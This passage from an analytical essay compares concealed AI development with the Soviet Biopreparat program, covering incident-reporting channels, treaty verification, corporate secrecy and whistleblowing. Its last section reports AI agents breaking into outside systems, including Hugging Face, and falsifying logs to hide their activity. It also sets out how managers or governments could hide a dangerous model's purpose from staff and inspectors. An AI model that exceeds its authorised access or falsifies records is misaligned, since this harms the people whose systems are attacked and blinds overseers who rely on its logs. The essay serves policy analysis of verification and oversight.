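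None of these statements mentions inspections. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows. On 16 November the United States announced new restrictions on remote access to certain advanced chips, which China opposed. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the restrictions to test the improved relations.

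The channel would probably work best for accidents that both governments were willing to admit. If a secret military model caused an accident, a truthful report would reveal the project. Soviet officials faced the same problem after the Sverdlovsk outbreak and blamed tainted meat.

### Arguments about the comparison

Few authors have compared AI research with Biopreparat. People who discuss AI treaties more often cite the BWC, either as proof that rivals can agree to ban a technology or as a warning about bans that nobody can check. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which studies several security agreements for lessons about AI, makes the most direct comparison. It calls Biopreparat the most significant breach of the BWC and attributes the breach to the treaty's reliance on self-reporting and lack of robust verification.

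This explanation is sound but incomplete, as the 1991 visits showed that access alone would not have settled the matter. The paper also repeats some doubtful claims about Biopreparat, such as that it employed more than 50,000 people and prepared biological agents for intercontinental missiles.

Biopreparat concealed a treaty violation, but no treaty forbids a government or company to train a powerful model. The Soviet nuclear program had no treaty violation to conceal either, yet officials still hid its plants from military rivals. Companies that have pledged to let in auditors, or that face lawsuits and new laws, might also want to hide an embarrassing project. The BWC does not name research or software, but it would still apply if someone used a model to develop a biological weapon.

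Ordinary commercial secrecy could help to hide a dangerous AI project, as routine Soviet secrecy helped to hide weapons programs, because a company could refuse questions about the project for the same reason it refuses other questions. This is possible even if AI companies keep secrets mainly to protect their business. Nothing in the disputes over METR's access suggests a different motive, and an investigator who took every redaction as a sign of weapons work would nearly always be wrong. But a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks.

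A stronger objection is that AI staff are free to leave. The Soviet defense minister refused to release Ken Alibek from Omutninsk, but the three researchers OpenAI fired published their complaints within about a week, and an Anthropic researcher who resigned over the dangers of AI drew lawmakers' attention. A large weapons project inside such a company would be hard to keep secret for fifteen years.

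But employees can only reveal what they know, and managers could hide the purpose of the work from most of them, as happened at Biopreparat. For example, they could ask a team to improve a model's chemistry skills without saying who had requested it. A government could also move the most sensitive work to people with security clearances, who might go to prison for talking about it. The objection is much stronger for private companies in countries with a free press than for a classified project.

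Finally, using a dangerous model may expose it. A model that attacks other people's computers gives the victims something to investigate, unlike a stockpile of anthrax, which can sit unnoticed in a bunker. OpenAI's agents affected computers outside the company, and the break-in led to investigations by METR and Redwood.

Outsiders can detect hidden work this way only if the model acts on the outside world and the victims can trace the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. A government could also use a model entirely on its own network to plan a weapon or develop a more capable model. The traces would then be in the government's own computer records, and outsiders would need an inspector or an informant to see them.
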